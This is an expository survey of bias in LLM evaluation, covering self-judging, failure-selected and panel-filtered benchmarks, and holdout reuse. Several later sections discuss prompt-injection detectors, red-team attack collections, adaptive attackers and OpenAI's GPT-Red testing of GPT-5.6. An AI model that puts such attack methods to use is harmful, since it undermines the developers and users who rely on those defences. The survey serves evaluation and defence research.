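A translation test can be run without an answer key, so any self-bias has to come from the texts or the judge. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured these two sources separately. Three models translated into English from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo, languages with relatively little text to train on. In one set-up, each model wrote the texts to translate and an independent scoring program rated the translations. In another, people wrote the texts and each model judged the translations. In a third, each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

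The table shows how many places higher a model ranked, out of three, under its own standard than under the other two models' standards. The paper reports these as negative numbers because a lower rank number is better.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judged the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

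When each model both wrote a test and judged the answers, it came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model showed more bias when it did both than when it only wrote the test. However, only Claude showed more bias from doing both than from judging alone. The judging figures come from different texts, and they warn against comparing these figures directly with the others. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model's own test is more biased when the model also judges the answers, but it doesn't show that the two biases add up.

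The writing bias seems to come partly from repetitive texts. Gemini's texts in the less familiar languages often repeated a phrase over and over, and Gemini was slightly better than the other models at removing its own repetitions when translating. Using the most varied quarter of each model's texts instead of the least varied quarter reduced the writing bias from 0.24 to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and removed it for Claude.

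Self-bias was smaller in languages that the models knew well. On open-ended chat questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost none, though GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 places. The three models also mostly agreed on how to rank three weaker open models. Self-bias is therefore most likely to change the result when a model writes a test that compares it with others of similar ability.

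### Do judges prefer their own answers?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models as judges. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. A model that writes the best answers should rank its own highly, so the paper compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

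Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average. All eight favoured themselves, from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. On a subset of 200 questions, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

A model can favour its own text even without seeing a name on it. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that training a model to recognise its own writing can also make it rank that writing higher when it acts as a judge.

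Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers in the medical study, so it is unclear who is right when the model that wrote an answer disagrees with the other judges. If one model knows about a new treatment, it may recommend the treatment in its answer and then, as a judge, give that answer a high score. This would count as self-preference in the study even if the model is correct.

Judges may also choose their own bad answers because they can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by repeating four earlier studies in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On one set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its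 own inferior answers 39.1% of its vote on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the replacements.

Across the four studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The evidence on model size is mixed. Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more self-preference left after the correction. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, found the largest effect in the smallest of eleven open models that answer questions about images. That model's score rose by 12.9 points when it graded its own answers, compared with an average of 2.6. The researchers didn't compare equally bad answers, so the smallest model may simply have been the least certain judge.

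Ansari and colleagues didn't use this control either, but uncertainty can't explain all of their result. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. That would look like self-preference in the Qwen models, whose answers usually came near the bottom. Claude Opus 5's answers had an average rank of 1.89, so random ranking would have the opposite effect, yet Opus 5 ranked them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did.

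### Splitting by author

Splitting one model's questions into random halves would not remove these biases. In the example with models A and B, each half would have about ten wrong entries in its key, and A would score about 90% on both. This agreement might make the score look more reliable.

A split by author assigns the questions, the answer key and the judging to models other than the one being tested. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests two ways to do this for judges. Developers can reserve one family of models for judging and never test it, or use a panel of judges and drop the vote of any judge related to the model being tested. The second method resembles cross-fitting with model families as the folds, though this comparison is an inference.

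*Silencer* uses several authors but doesn't fully separate them from the models being tested. Its procedure has four steps.

1. The models share their lists of topics before writing questions.
2. They reword one another's questions.
3. Each author sees the other models' answers and revises its key.
4. The system combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test.

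Averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the reduction in bias came from pooling the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, simple pooling then lowered it to 0.022, and weighting lowered it to 0.014. With seven equal contributors, each model still writes a seventh of the test, which reduces its advantage but doesn't remove it. A model that wrote none of the questions could be at a slight disadvantage.

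A strict split would score each model only on questions that unrelated models wrote and labelled. Models would then take different tests, so developers would have to adjust for difficulty, perhaps by comparing every model with the same reference models. *Silencer* doesn't test this kind of split.

### Mistakes that different authors share

*Silencer*'s measure of self-bias can't detect a mistake that every model makes. If B gave exactly the same answers as A in the example, both would score 90%. A's measured self-bias would be zero even though both scores would be ten points too high, and replacing A's answer key with one from B wouldn't correct them.

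SemVerBench includes 27 yes-or-no questions about a rule in Cargo, the package manager for the Rust programming language. Under this rule, a requirement of ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, so version 1.0.5 doesn't qualify, but models tend to say that it does. All six models tested, from three companies, scored about 60% on these questions, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 56%. Because the questions have only two possible answers, models that get the same question wrong must give the same answer. If one of these models had written the answer key, the others would have received credit for every mistake they shared with it. Chen and Liu found the problem because software had computed the key.

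Such overlaps may come partly from shared training data, which St. Amand and colleagues cite, along with similar designs and training goals, as a possible reason why different models write alike. Models can also have similar tastes when they judge text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models tended to prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

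Using another model from the same family probably helps least. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers, including their own, an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If judges had favoured only their own answers, including the other model's answer would have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6 places. Ansari and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but their figures imply a preference of about 1.2 places for the other model's answer and 1.4 for the judge's own, assuming that the averages weight all judges and answers equally.

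When a program can compute the answers, as in SemVerBench, developers don't need answer keys written by a model. For open-ended questions, they could calibrate the judge on a small set of trusted labels, as Landesberg and Narayan did. But those labels came from GPT-5, and catching mistakes that models share would require labels from people.

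## What do tests chosen for a model's failures measure?

A model can shape a test without writing any of it if items are chosen because the model failed them. Developers often try out a large pool of questions on one or more models and keep the ones the models get wrong, since a question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better. Safety testers do much the same in *red-teaming*, where they try to make a model misbehave and save the inputs that succeed.

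### Luck and difficulty

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. The model fails 900 of them 5% of the time and the other 100 50% of the time. The developer runs the model once on each prompt and keeps the ones the model fails. On average, the developer keeps 45 of the easier prompts and 50 of the harder ones, or 95 altogether.

| What the developer measures | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The outputs that selected the 95 prompts | 100% |
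| New outputs on the same 95 prompts | 28.7% |
| Outputs on a new sample of prompts from the same source | 9.5% |

The first figure is 100% because the test includes only prompts that the model failed. If the developer runs the model again on the same prompts, it fails about 2 of the 45 easier ones and 25 of the 50 harder ones, for a failure rate of 28.7%. The rate drops because many prompts got into the test through one unlucky output. Scoring that same output is a case of own-sample influence, which new outputs remove.

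The 95 selected prompts are harder for this model, so the failure rate stays above 9.5% even with new outputs. The harder group made up a tenth of the original prompts but more than half of the selected ones. This is shared-source influence, because the developer selected the prompts using earlier outputs from the same policy. Cross-fitting wouldn't remove it. If the developer sampled two outputs per prompt, used one to select and the other to score, and then swapped them, both estimates would average 28.7%.

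Luck can also make retraining look effective. Suppose the developer retrains the model and tests it again on the 95 prompts. The failure rate would fall from 100% to 28.7% even if the retraining did nothing.

Choosing prompts that one model failed can also bias comparisons with other models. Suppose a second model also fails 9.5% of all prompts, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's. It will fail about 9.5% of the 95 selected prompts, so the first model will seem to fail three times as often, even when tested on new outputs. If the same prompts are difficult for both models, the comparison will be fair, but both will look worse than they are.

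To estimate the population rate of 9.5%, the developer can use a new sample of prompts that nobody selected for failure. Alternatively, the developer can run the model again on a random sample of the 905 discarded prompts, of which it fails about 7.5%. Averaging the failure rates of the kept and discarded groups, weighted by size, recovers the 9.5%. A test made of failures is still useful for finding things to fix. If a model fails one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain no failures.

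### Filtering against one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how this kind of selection affects benchmarks. They used a version of AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples, with each of 18 models as the *adversary*, the model that does the filtering. The algorithm works in four steps.

1. Partly train the adversary on the task and record its internal representation of each example.
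2. Fit many simple classifiers to these representations, each on a random part of the training data.
3. Drop the test examples that a large enough share of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round removes few examples.

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. In MNLI, one of the four data sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored 80–90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%.

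The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because nearly all the scores on the hardest versions of MNLI were between 35% and 45%. But no model rose in the ranking on a test that its own pretrained base had filtered, and all but the weakest models fell several places. Phang and colleagues had trained the scored models separately from the versions that did the filtering, so none of the scored outputs had helped to choose the test. The disadvantage came from the shared base, so it is closer to shared-source than to own-sample influence.

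Tests that people write to fool a particular model show signs of the same problem. In the later rounds of ANLI, a collection of such tests, most models scored about as well as guessing, but the model the writers had been trying to fool scored well below that.

Filtering also favoured examples that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and they agreed less on the examples that survived a stronger adversary. Some of those examples may be difficult and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Selecting a model's failures can greatly increase the share of mislabelled questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, but 20 questions have a wrong answer key. The model fails 98 of the 980 sound questions. It also answers about 18 of the faulty ones correctly, but these count as failures. Faulty questions are therefore 2% of the pool but about 16% of the failures.

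Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against using the adversary to measure how hard the filtered test is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives an example of why. The test was a bank of 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and dropped the items it got right five or more times.

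The test looked clean when judged by Haiku, which scored 20.4% on the 8,128 remaining items without seeing the questions, but GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. All but four of the 18 other models stayed close to chance after a correction for their bias toward certain answer positions. The filter had removed the items that Haiku could guess but left many that a stronger model could. HeurekaBench's filter, which relies on two particular models, could have the same weakness.

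### A panel member's own vote

Many newer benchmarks use a panel of models to filter their questions or tasks. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved and that meet its other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

A model tends to score too high on a test it wrote, but voting on a panel like this can only lower its score. Suppose a panel of eight keeps a task if three or fewer members solve it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly three of the other seven solve the task. The panel then keeps the task if A fails it and drops it if A solves it, since A's success brings the total to four.

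Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves this for any panel, threshold and pool of questions, as long as the outputs that voted are also the outputs that get scored. The proof compares two versions of the test, one in which A votes and one in which an outside model, B, takes A's place. Let S be A's score when B votes, and n the number of tasks kept when A votes. Let e be the number of tasks that survive only when A votes, all of which A failed, and l the number that survive only when B votes, all of which A solved. A's own vote then lowers its score by

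(eS + l(1 − S)) / n.

Nothing in this expression can be negative. Suppose A solves 40 of the 100 tasks kept with B on the panel. Putting A back on the panel adds six tasks that A failed and removes four that it solved. A now solves 36 of 102 tasks, so its score falls from 40% to 35.3%.

The penalty depends on how often one vote is decisive. Li measured it as the difference between a panel member's score when an outside model replaced it and its score when the outside model replaced another member. Li used stored results from BigCodeBench and from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and applied the published rules to 100 random panels of each size.

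On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. The penalty was roughly inversely proportional to panel size. On MMLU, the penalty was larger and fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. Leaderboards often separate models by less than one point, so a four-point penalty can easily change a ranking.

### Outputs and models that didn't vote

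A larger panel reduces the influence of a model's own samples, but a model can be at a disadvantage even when none of its scored outputs were used in the vote. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with detailed documentation and the other with a short instruction. Li had panels vote using outputs from the detailed format, then scored the members on outputs from the short one. With eight models, members lost 1.24 points on the outputs that weren't used in the vote, compared with 4.05 on those that were. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, between 31% and 34% of the penalty remained, whichever format was used for voting.

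Roughly a third of the penalty therefore remained on outputs that were not used in the selection. This is like the 28.7% in the example, where new outputs remove the luck but the test still contains tasks that are hard for that model. The share probably depends on how similar the two sets of outputs are. A second attempt in the same format might share more failures with the first than an attempt in a different format would, but Li had only one run of each model in each format.

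The effect also appeared in models that hadn't voted. Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel. The first had four members from a single *line*, meaning a series of related models such as Llama. The second kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from other lines. Non-voting models from the first line scored 0.66 points lower on tasks chosen by the first panel, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. The effect was detectable in six of the seven lines tested, ranging from 0.33 to 1 point. It was no longer detectable with a 16-member panel, which Li could test only on Qwen because no other line had enough models.

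This is small compared with the 4.07 points a member loses through its own vote, but a larger panel doesn't always reduce the influence of other members in the same line. On MMLU, the part of the penalty that came from those members showed no sign of falling as random panels grew, because larger panels also contained more of them.

MMLU-Pro offers a less controlled test. Four of the eight models on its panel were Llama-2 models. Li had stored MMLU results for five of the eight, from runs other than the ones used for voting. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five scored 1.68 points lower than would be expected from similar models. The gap was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b, while Yi-6B did slightly better than expected. A similar estimate on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions gave a gap of 1.57 points, but random groups of models that weren't on the panel fairly often had gaps that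 large.

Li then looked for pairs of models whose order clearly reversed between the full set of questions and the kept ones, and found none among the five panel models and 70 unrelated ones. Adding 79 models derived from the panel's members produced 36 reversals, and in every one the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. This is suggestive, but MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after filtering them, and the available data can't separate the effects of filtering and review.

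### Choosing questions with half of the models

The simplest way to keep a model's own answers from affecting which questions it is scored on is to leave it off the panel that selects them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used six models to select questions, keeping those that at least one of the six got wrong, and then scored the seventh. Selection lowered scores by 8–16%. Held-out models of middling ability scored within 3% of the average for the models that selected the questions, and the strongest held-out models scored higher, in line with their results on the full set.

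Leaving a model out still doesn't make the test representative of the original questions. A model scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions and 59.0% on the 1,696 that the benchmark kept. Its own vote can't explain the drop, because the benchmark removed the easiest questions for everyone.

Leave-one-out selection still lets models related to the one being judged influence which test items are chosen. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, divide models by owner (whoever released them) and hold out more than the single model.

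1. Put each owner's models entirely in one half or the other.
2. Use the results of one half to choose questions.
3. Fix that choice and score the models in the other half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

They call this cross-fitting and cite Chernozhukov and colleagues for it. They kept the half of the questions that least favoured any family of models over equally capable models from other families, rather than selecting for failure. Overall rankings on the five benchmarks stayed much the same, but close comparisons often changed. On four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places, 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random sets of questions of the same size and similar difficulty. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the chosen questions caused no more reversals than random ones.

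Li discusses the same design as a remedy for filters that keep failures, and notes that it removes a model's own vote by construction. It may not remove the influence of related models, because different owners can release models from the same line. In Zheng and Yang's data, the same five families appear in both halves, and questions that favoured a family in one half tended to favour it in the other. Keeping each line in one half would be stricter, but it would work only as far as developers know which models are related, and it couldn't remove the effect of weaknesses that all lines share.

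Scores are also harder to compare across halves, because models in different halves take different tests. Li used a similar split, this time by line, to estimate how hard questions were, and left out pairs of unrelated models from different halves. A developer who wanted to rank all the models together would need some common questions, chosen without reference to failures, to link the two scales.

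### Splitting a collection of attacks

Red-teamers face a related choice when they split the attacks they have found between training a defence and testing it. A successful attack usually has many close variants. Suppose a search finds 20 kinds of attack, with 50 variants of each. If the developer sets aside a random 10% for testing, nearly every kind will appear in both the training and test sets. A defence that recognises those 20 kinds and nothing else will get a perfect score. To avoid this, the developer would have to hold out whole kinds of attack.

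In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) compared the two kinds of split for a detector of *prompt injections*, inputs that try to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The data set had 5,441 harmless and malicious prompts built from templates. On a random split, the detector's accuracy was 100%, and 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

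Adding just 24 examples of the withheld attack types to the detector's training data raised its performance on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. So once the training data includes even a few examples of a type of attack, that type is no longer a good test of whether the detector generalises.

Attacks can also share a source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of harmless and malicious prompts and trained detectors on a language model's internal activations. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. AUC was 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which never tests a detector on a prompt it trained on, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

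Fomin's explanation is that a detector can learn to recognise collections instead of attacks. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing a prompt's collection was often enough to classify it. A separate classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time. As with a random split of one policy's samples, the detector is tested on new prompts from sources it was trained on. Sometimes the test prompts themselves are also in the training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures the overlap between one released detector's training data and the benchmark its good reputation is based on.

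Developers can also split by attacker. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model to refuse prompts that one automated attacker had produced, then tested each copy against several attackers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attacker used to train the defence | Success of the same attacker | Success of Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|
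| None | – | 92.55% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 1.76% | 83.24% |
| GFN | 4.69% | 22.53% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.75% | 0.75% |

The model trained against Rainbow Teaming looks almost completely safe when tested against the same attacker, but hardly protected when tested against another. How well protection transfers also depends on which attacker supplies the training data. A model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts resisted nearly all of GFN's, but a model trained on GFN's prompts resisted far fewer of Stable-GFlowNet's. Kwon and colleagues developed Stable-GFlowNet, so an independent comparison of the attackers would be useful, but the effect of testing a defence only against the attacker it was trained on is large either way.

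### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI combined several of these splits in a large project in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find prompt injections by playing it against defending models that trained at the same time. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which they tested in four ways against indirect injections, which arrive in material such as web pages and files.

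| Test | What training left out | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | The more successful half of a set of attacks | Resisted more than half |
| New scenarios | One data set from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted more than half |
| GPT-Red run again on each new model | The scenarios of a 2025 public competition | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
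| Attacks by people in that competition | The attacks themselves | None succeeded |

The best result on the attacks and scenarios in the first two rows was 89%. Holding out the stronger half of the attacks makes a harder test than a random split, because the model has to cope with attacks that work better than any in its training data. Wallace and colleagues averaged each attack's success over several trials before ranking it, which reduces the role of luck in the ranking. But they chose these attacks because they worked, so the result is weak evidence of how often a typical attack would succeed. The results range from no successful attacks to a substantial share, which shows how much a single "robustness" figure depends on which test is chosen.

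Leaving agentic coding out of training tests whether resistance learned in other settings carries over to it. But the attacks still came from GPT-Red, so the defence could have learned to recognise patterns that GPT-Red's attacks share across settings, a problem that only the attacks by people avoid.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these splits can still overstate a defence's robustness if the held-out attacks never change. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, and a red-team search finds attacks that use only the six easiest to discover. The developer trains on half of the attacks and fixes all six weaknesses. Every held-out attack then fails, and the model gets a perfect robustness score. A real attacker who failed with those six would look for the other four.

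Fixed tests also leave out the effect of repeated attempts. If each attack on a defended model has an independent 1% chance of success, a fixed test will show that the defence stops 99% of attacks. But an attacker who can try 200 times will get through at least once 87% of the time, and one who learns from each attempt should need fewer tries. Fomin describes 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and concluded that fixed tests overstate robustness.

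A stored collection of attacks is also biased against the model it came from. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then took the attacks that had beaten one model and replayed them on the other eight, where many failed. If a developer built a test from the attacks that beat one of those models and used it to compare all nine, the own-vote penalty would apply with a panel of one, and that model would look worse than the others even if they were equally vulnerable to attacks found against them.

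The developer can instead run the attacker afresh against each model, with the same number of attempts, and report how success grows with more attempts. Wallace and colleagues did this in the competition scenarios. The developer should then repeat each successful attack several times on new outputs, because a long search will also turn up attacks that succeeded by luck. The result measures what a particular attacker can find with a given amount of effort. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would run into failures, which requires a random sample of ordinary prompts.

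The choice of attacker still matters, as Kwon and colleagues' results show. Their attackers apparently couldn't adapt to the defended models, so the low success rates in their table could understate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The attacks from the competition were independent of GPT-Red, but people had written them against other models and couldn't revise them. None of the four tests used an attacker that was both independent of the training and free to adapt. Outside red-teamers could meet both conditions if the developer gave them the finished model and kept their attacks out of its training until the test was over.

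## What does independence cost over many rounds?

Any held-out data, including attacks that a developer keeps out of training, is a fair test only until the developer acts on the results. Even before then, keeping data separate requires more labels and computing and makes estimates somewhat less precise.

### Labels and computing

With n labelled comparisons and K folds, a developer trains K standards, each on n(K − 1)/K comparisons. The figures below are for 10,000 comparisons.

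| Folds | Comparisons per standard | Standards to train | Comparisons processed in one pass | Extra random error per standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | – |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 41% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 12% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 5% |

The last column assumes that random error shrinks like 1/√n, which may not hold for a large reward model. Two folds need no more computing than an unsplit standard, but each standard learns from half the data. Ten folds recover most of the lost precision but need nine times the computing. Comparisons between numbers of folds can mislead if total training differs. In PAVE, the gain from two folds disappeared when training budgets were equal.

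Sometimes splitting the data improves accuracy very little, if at all. In *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2024) forecast demand for an online fashion retailer at different discounts. They trained auxiliary models of demand and discounts on two folds of products, then compared the result with a version without the split. On simulated data for about 4,500 products, the average forecast error under the usual pricing rule was 10.0 with cross-fitting and 10.1 without. At other discounts it was 12.4 for both. The average error in the estimated effect of price was slightly larger with cross-fitting, at 25.0 compared with 22.9, though results varied by about that much between training runs. The comparison may have favoured cross-fitting, because Schultz and colleagues tuned the settings for the cross-fitted version and reused them for the other.

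### Luck in the split

A different random division of the data gives different standards and different scores. When Ahrens and colleagues repeat the procedure and take the median, they also widen the standard error to reflect the disagreement between repetitions. If repetition s gives an estimate θ̂_s with standard error SE_s, the combined standard error is

√( median over s of [ SE_s² + (θ̂_s − θ̂_median)² ] ).

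In their hospital example, the standard error was roughly $940. An estimate $140 from the median would raise it to only about $950, so the random choice of split mattered much less than ordinary sampling noise. They used 15 folds because the data covered only 656 households. They know of no formal reason to prefer the median to the mean.

A developer could do the same with reward models by giving each answer the median of several held-out scores. Five repetitions with five folds would mean training 25 reward models, which takes 20 times as much computing as training one model on all the data. The developer would have to take the median before training the policy, because there is no obvious way to take the median of several finished policies.

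### Scores on different scales

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so reward models fitted to different folds can differ by a constant even if they make the same prediction for every comparison. This matters when a developer ranks answers from different folds together. Suppose two reward models are equally good, but one scores every answer a standard deviation higher. If the developer keeps the top 20% of all answers, about 82% of them will come from the higher-scoring model's fold.

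The constant cancels out if the developer keeps each prompt in one fold and compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, but the reward models' scores can still differ in spread. If one model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, its prompts will have twice as much influence on the policy unless the developer rescales the scores.

To rank answers across prompts, the developer can have every reward model score the same set of reference answers, which none of them trained on, then rescale each model's scores so that all the models have the same average and spread on that set. The reference answers don't need labels, so this takes fairly little extra work.

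### How one update uses up the folds

In causal inference, the analyst usually splits the data, computes an estimate and stops, but in RLHF training the policy changes and then produces more data.

1. The starting policy writes answers, people compare them, and the developer divides the comparisons into folds A and B.
2. The developer fits a reward model to each fold and uses it to score the other fold's answers.
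3. The policy trains on all of these scores, so it now depends on the labels in both folds.
4. The updated policy writes new answers, and the developer needs a standard to score them.

Reusing the reward model from fold A in step 4 can show an improvement when quality hasn't changed, even though that model has never seen the new answers. Suppose that, by chance, the labels in fold A slightly favoured bullet points, which don't affect quality. In step 2, this error was unrelated to the answers in fold B, because the starting policy wrote them before anyone labelled fold A. By step 4, the policy has learned to use more bullet points, and the reward model from fold A gives the new answers higher scores for them.

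The statistical argument for splitting holds the first half of the data fixed and treats the second half as independent of it. The new answers depend on fold A, because its labels helped shape the policy that wrote them, but they are independent of each other given the current policy. If people label them afresh, with errors unrelated to the earlier ones, the developer can divide these comparisons into two new folds and the argument applies again. The new labels can correct fold A's chance preference for bullet points, because they have no tendency to repeat it. They won't correct a preference the labellers really hold, which would appear in every round.

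Strict independence would mean discarding comparisons from earlier rounds, yet Wolf and colleagues found in their experiments that keeping all of them worked best. By the fourth round, they could train a reward model on comparisons for 4,000 instructions, whereas a strict two-fold version would have left each reward model with 500.

Even this version is only an approximation. A round of reinforcement learning normally contains many updates, and after the first one the policy already depends on the reward models that will score its next answers. Restoring independence would take new labels after every update, or half a million comparisons for 500 updates at 1,000 comparisons each. How much the approximation matters presumably depends on how far the policy moves before the developer collects new labels.

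### How reuse wears out a test

A developer could instead set data aside and use it only to check progress. This works for the first check, but not reliably after the developer uses the result to decide what to do next.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a secret answer key. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers and sees the score for each. They flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote among the sets. Their final submission will score about 60%, although it uses no knowledge of the subject. With 400 sets it would score about 69%. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that this method can make the error of ordinary competition scoring grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

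Even without bad intentions, a developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the best will tend to keep one whose score was lucky. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, describe the same kind of optimistic bias that affects Q-learning. This bias arises even if every estimate is unbiased. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a random error of two points, the best score will be about three points too high on average.

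### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data while revealing little about it. An analyst can ask about any average, such as a model's accuracy. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, then takes these steps.

1. Compute the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, return the training average. The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data.
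3. If they differ by more than a threshold, return the held-out average with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The threshold is also slightly random. This noise makes the answers differentially private, which limits how much the analyst's next question can depend on any one held-out item.

For a given accuracy, the total number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items. The number of questions that reveal overfitting must grow more slowly than the square of the number of held-out items, so doubling the held-out set allows up to about four times as many such questions. But the formula in the proof requires about 69 million held-out items to answer 1,000 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten.

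Dwork and colleagues used much less data and noise in their experiment. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. They picked features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored above 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could beat 50% on new ones. They point out that cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because they would still have used the same data to choose the features and test the result. When they checked the features through Thresholdout instead, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second version, where 20 features carried real information about the label, Thresholdout still let them find a good classifier.

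### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where people mainly need to know the best score so far. It compares each submission's score with the previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

With steps of five percentage points, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A short list of the improvements and when they happened contains all the feedback anyone received, so competitors can't learn much about the answer key. With n test items and k submissions, the error in the best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For a given error, k can therefore grow roughly exponentially with n.

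The alternative is to use new questions for every score. The table shows how many questions each approach needs to keep the error within ten points with 95% confidence, using formulas from Blum and Hardt. The Ladder uses five-point steps.

| Scores requested | New questions every time, in total | One set of questions with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 41,000 | 40,000 |
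| 1,000 | 530,000 | 50,000 |

For ten rounds of training, writing new questions each round takes far fewer questions in total than the Ladder, and it gives an accurate score for every version instead of only the best one. The Ladder starts to need fewer questions at around 100 scores. A reserve that the developer uses only once, at the end, needs fewer than 200 questions for the same precision, but it can't guide training.

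These are worst-case figures, and ordinary reuse can do less harm. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, they found that the site's usual scoring had caused little overfitting.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds random noise to the method, so the error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error then takes 5.7 times as many test questions instead of eight times as many. The paper also explains that restricting feedback to the best score matters because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² queries if each can depend on previous answers.

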